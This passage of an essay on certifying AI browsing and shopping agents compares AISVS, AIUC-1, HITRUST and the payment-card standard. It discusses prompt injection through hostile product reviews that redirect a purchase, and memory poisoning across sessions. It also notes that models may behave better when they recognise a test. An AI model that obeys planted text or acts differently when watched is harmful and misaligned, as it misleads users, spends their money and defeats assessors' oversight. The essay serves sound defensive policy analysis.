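Some attacks have no accepted test. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, classified 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. An agent could pass every test in the survey and still be open to false information planted in its memory. Chu sorted the papers alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but the lack of such a benchmark is a clear gap.

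A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. The April draft of AISVS addressed this only at the third level, for systems with the highest security needs. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* argues that it belongs at the first level, because every other test result depends on it. The post also criticises AISVS for giving no way to decide what detection rate is good enough. It calls for a method for setting such figures rather than one fixed number, which seems right for products as different as a page summariser and a shopping agent.

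### Requirements on process

A process requirement covers how a company works. The company might have to attack its own product regularly, publish a way to report flaws, and fix them within a set time. An auditor can check this from records without deciding which defence is best or how many attacks are enough.

AIUC makes a reasonable case for including such duties. In its response to the Financial Stability Board, it recommends that banks repeat the relevant checks after any significant change to an agent, such as a new model, a new tool or a higher approval threshold. Quarterly tests alone could miss such changes. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 seven weeks after it published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, so a browser could have switched models twice between quarterly tests.

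The objection to requiring a process is that a company can follow it and still sell a vulnerable product. Under an older draft of an AI security requirement from HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, assessors look for evidence that "a written or undocumented risk treatment process exists" and find out how often the company applied it. Neither check shows whether a prompt injection would succeed against the product.

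Rules on patch times can reward companies for closing a report before the flaw is fixed. Under a rule that counted the days until a report was closed, Perplexity would have received credit for its first, incomplete fix for Zenity's attack on local files, and Anthropic for repairing a Claude in Chrome flaw that Manifold Security later found still present. The count should end only when the person who reported the flaw, or another outside tester, confirms that the attack and close variations of it no longer work.

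### What an assessor could establish about the earphones purchase

The table shows how an assessor would apply one published control of each kind to an agent that buys earphones with a saved card on a page containing a hostile review.

| Kind of requirement | Published control | What the assessor could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | AISVS draft: block financial transfers until a person approves | Whether the agent can place an order without approval on the shops tested | Whether it recognises a purchase on other shops, and whether the user would notice the wrong product |
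| Test | AIUC-1: adversarial testing every quarter | How often the planted reviews changed the order in the version tested | How often new attacks would work, or the same attacks on the next model |
| Process | AIUC-1: assign owners and deadlines for flaws found in testing | Whether the company recorded the flaw and met its deadline | Whether the repaired agent resists a reworded review |

The evidence for the design control depends on how the assessor checks that control. In LatticeFlow's *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions*, the operator describes the agent's tools and approval steps and says which actions need approval. A model then checks whether the description includes an approval step for each of these actions, and looks for other risky actions that the operator left out. This could reveal that nobody planned an approval step for orders, but not that the step fails when a shop's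 "Buy now" button skips the basket. The assessor would have to place orders at many shops to find that out.

The agent needs supervision under the Rule of Two because it has all three properties: it reads reviews, can use the card and can buy things. A developer could argue that masking the reviews removes the first property, but the agent would still receive answers based on them. The rule does not specify whether those answers count as untrustworthy input, so two assessors could disagree about the same product.

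No control in the table deals well with a review that steers the agent to a different pair at the same price. The AISVS draft lists the recipient and amount among the details an approval request must show, and both would look normal here. The draft has no requirement to tell the user that a stranger's review influenced the choice. It would be useful to also require software to show where the data behind an action came from, as the Cumulative Consent Ledger does, although the ledger's developers did not test it on shopping.

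A stricter assessor could combine the controls. The design control would limit what a fooled agent can do, testers would look for ways around that limit, and the process control would require new tests whenever the model changes. Even then, the result would apply only to the product and settings that the assessor examined.

### Who gains from the wording

The people who write these texts often work for companies that will profit from them. Wilson works for the security company Exabeam, and Bargury co-founded Zenity. In September, OWASP's generative AI project announced new sponsors, including WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which both sell protection for AI systems. In the same announcement, the project said it had received a donated Agent Control Standard, meant to help developers enforce limits while an agent runs. WitnessAI's chief executive praised it as an important step.

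These connections don't make the advice wrong, and much of the expertise is in such companies. But a requirement's wording can create a market. Every developer would have to build or buy a filter to meet a requirement for real-time filtering, but could meet a requirement to stop unauthorised purchases without one.

Auditors gain from requirements that call for regular outside checks. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises audits for AIUC-1, and Beard's article urges companies to adopt AISVS early. Because the vendor chooses its own AIUC-1 auditor, audit firms that want repeat business have a reason to be lenient.

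AIUC has the most roles, since it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares it to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a certified agent that caused a claim. This gives them an incentive to be careful, but only about insured losses. A user whose private messages leak may never make a claim that reaches the insurer. AIUC declares its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods could give many companies the same false confidence.

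Large AI companies have an advantage under almost any wording of a requirement. *The First Real Standard for AI Security* estimates that many teams using another company's model control only about 10% of what AISVS covers. Google and Anthropic make both a model and the agent built on it, so they can change either one to comply. A small browser company has to rely on its supplier's evidence. The post suggests separate lists of duties for the model supplier and the developer, which would clarify what each has to prove.

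### The payment card precedent

The payment card industry shows how a private standard can become compulsory without a law. Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their security rules into the PCI Data Security Standard in 2004, and two years later founded a council to maintain it. The card networks, not the council, enforce the standard. They impose it on banks, which write it into their contracts with shops. A shop that doesn't comply may have to pay penalties or may lose the ability to take cards.

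The standard uses all three kinds of requirement. Shops may not store a card's security code after a payment goes through, which is a design rule. They must also pass outside scans of any internet-facing systems every three months and have a plan for responding to incidents. The largest merchants normally hire a council-approved assessor, while many smaller ones fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

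Version 4.0, published in 2022, also avoids requiring one architecture. An organisation can replace many of the prescribed controls with its own if it shows an assessor that they achieve the same stated objective. A standard for browsing agents could similarly state that a stranger's text must not cause an unapproved purchase, list masking as one accepted method, and let developers prove that another works. This would suit a young field, but assessors would need enough skill to test unfamiliar designs.

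The precedent also shows the limits of a certificate. Target, an American retailer, said that it had been certified as meeting the card standard in September 2013. Within three months, attackers stole about 40 million of its customers' card numbers. A certificate describes a company's security only at the time of the assessment. The breach does not prove that the standard is useless, since the standard may have prevented others.

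Retailers have long complained that the card networks write the rules and leave shops to pay for them. A standard for agents could cause a similar dispute if browser makers required every site operator to label its reviews. But since March 2025 the card standard has required many shops to keep an inventory of the scripts on their payment pages and justify each one. This inventory could help them find third-party content that needs a label.

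Visa and Mastercard already have programmes for approving or registering shopping agents, so they could make injection tests and approval rules a condition of taking part. They would have a financial reason to do so if hijacked agents led to disputed payments. Their contracts could cover the earphones order, but not an agent that posts a login code on a forum or deletes a project.
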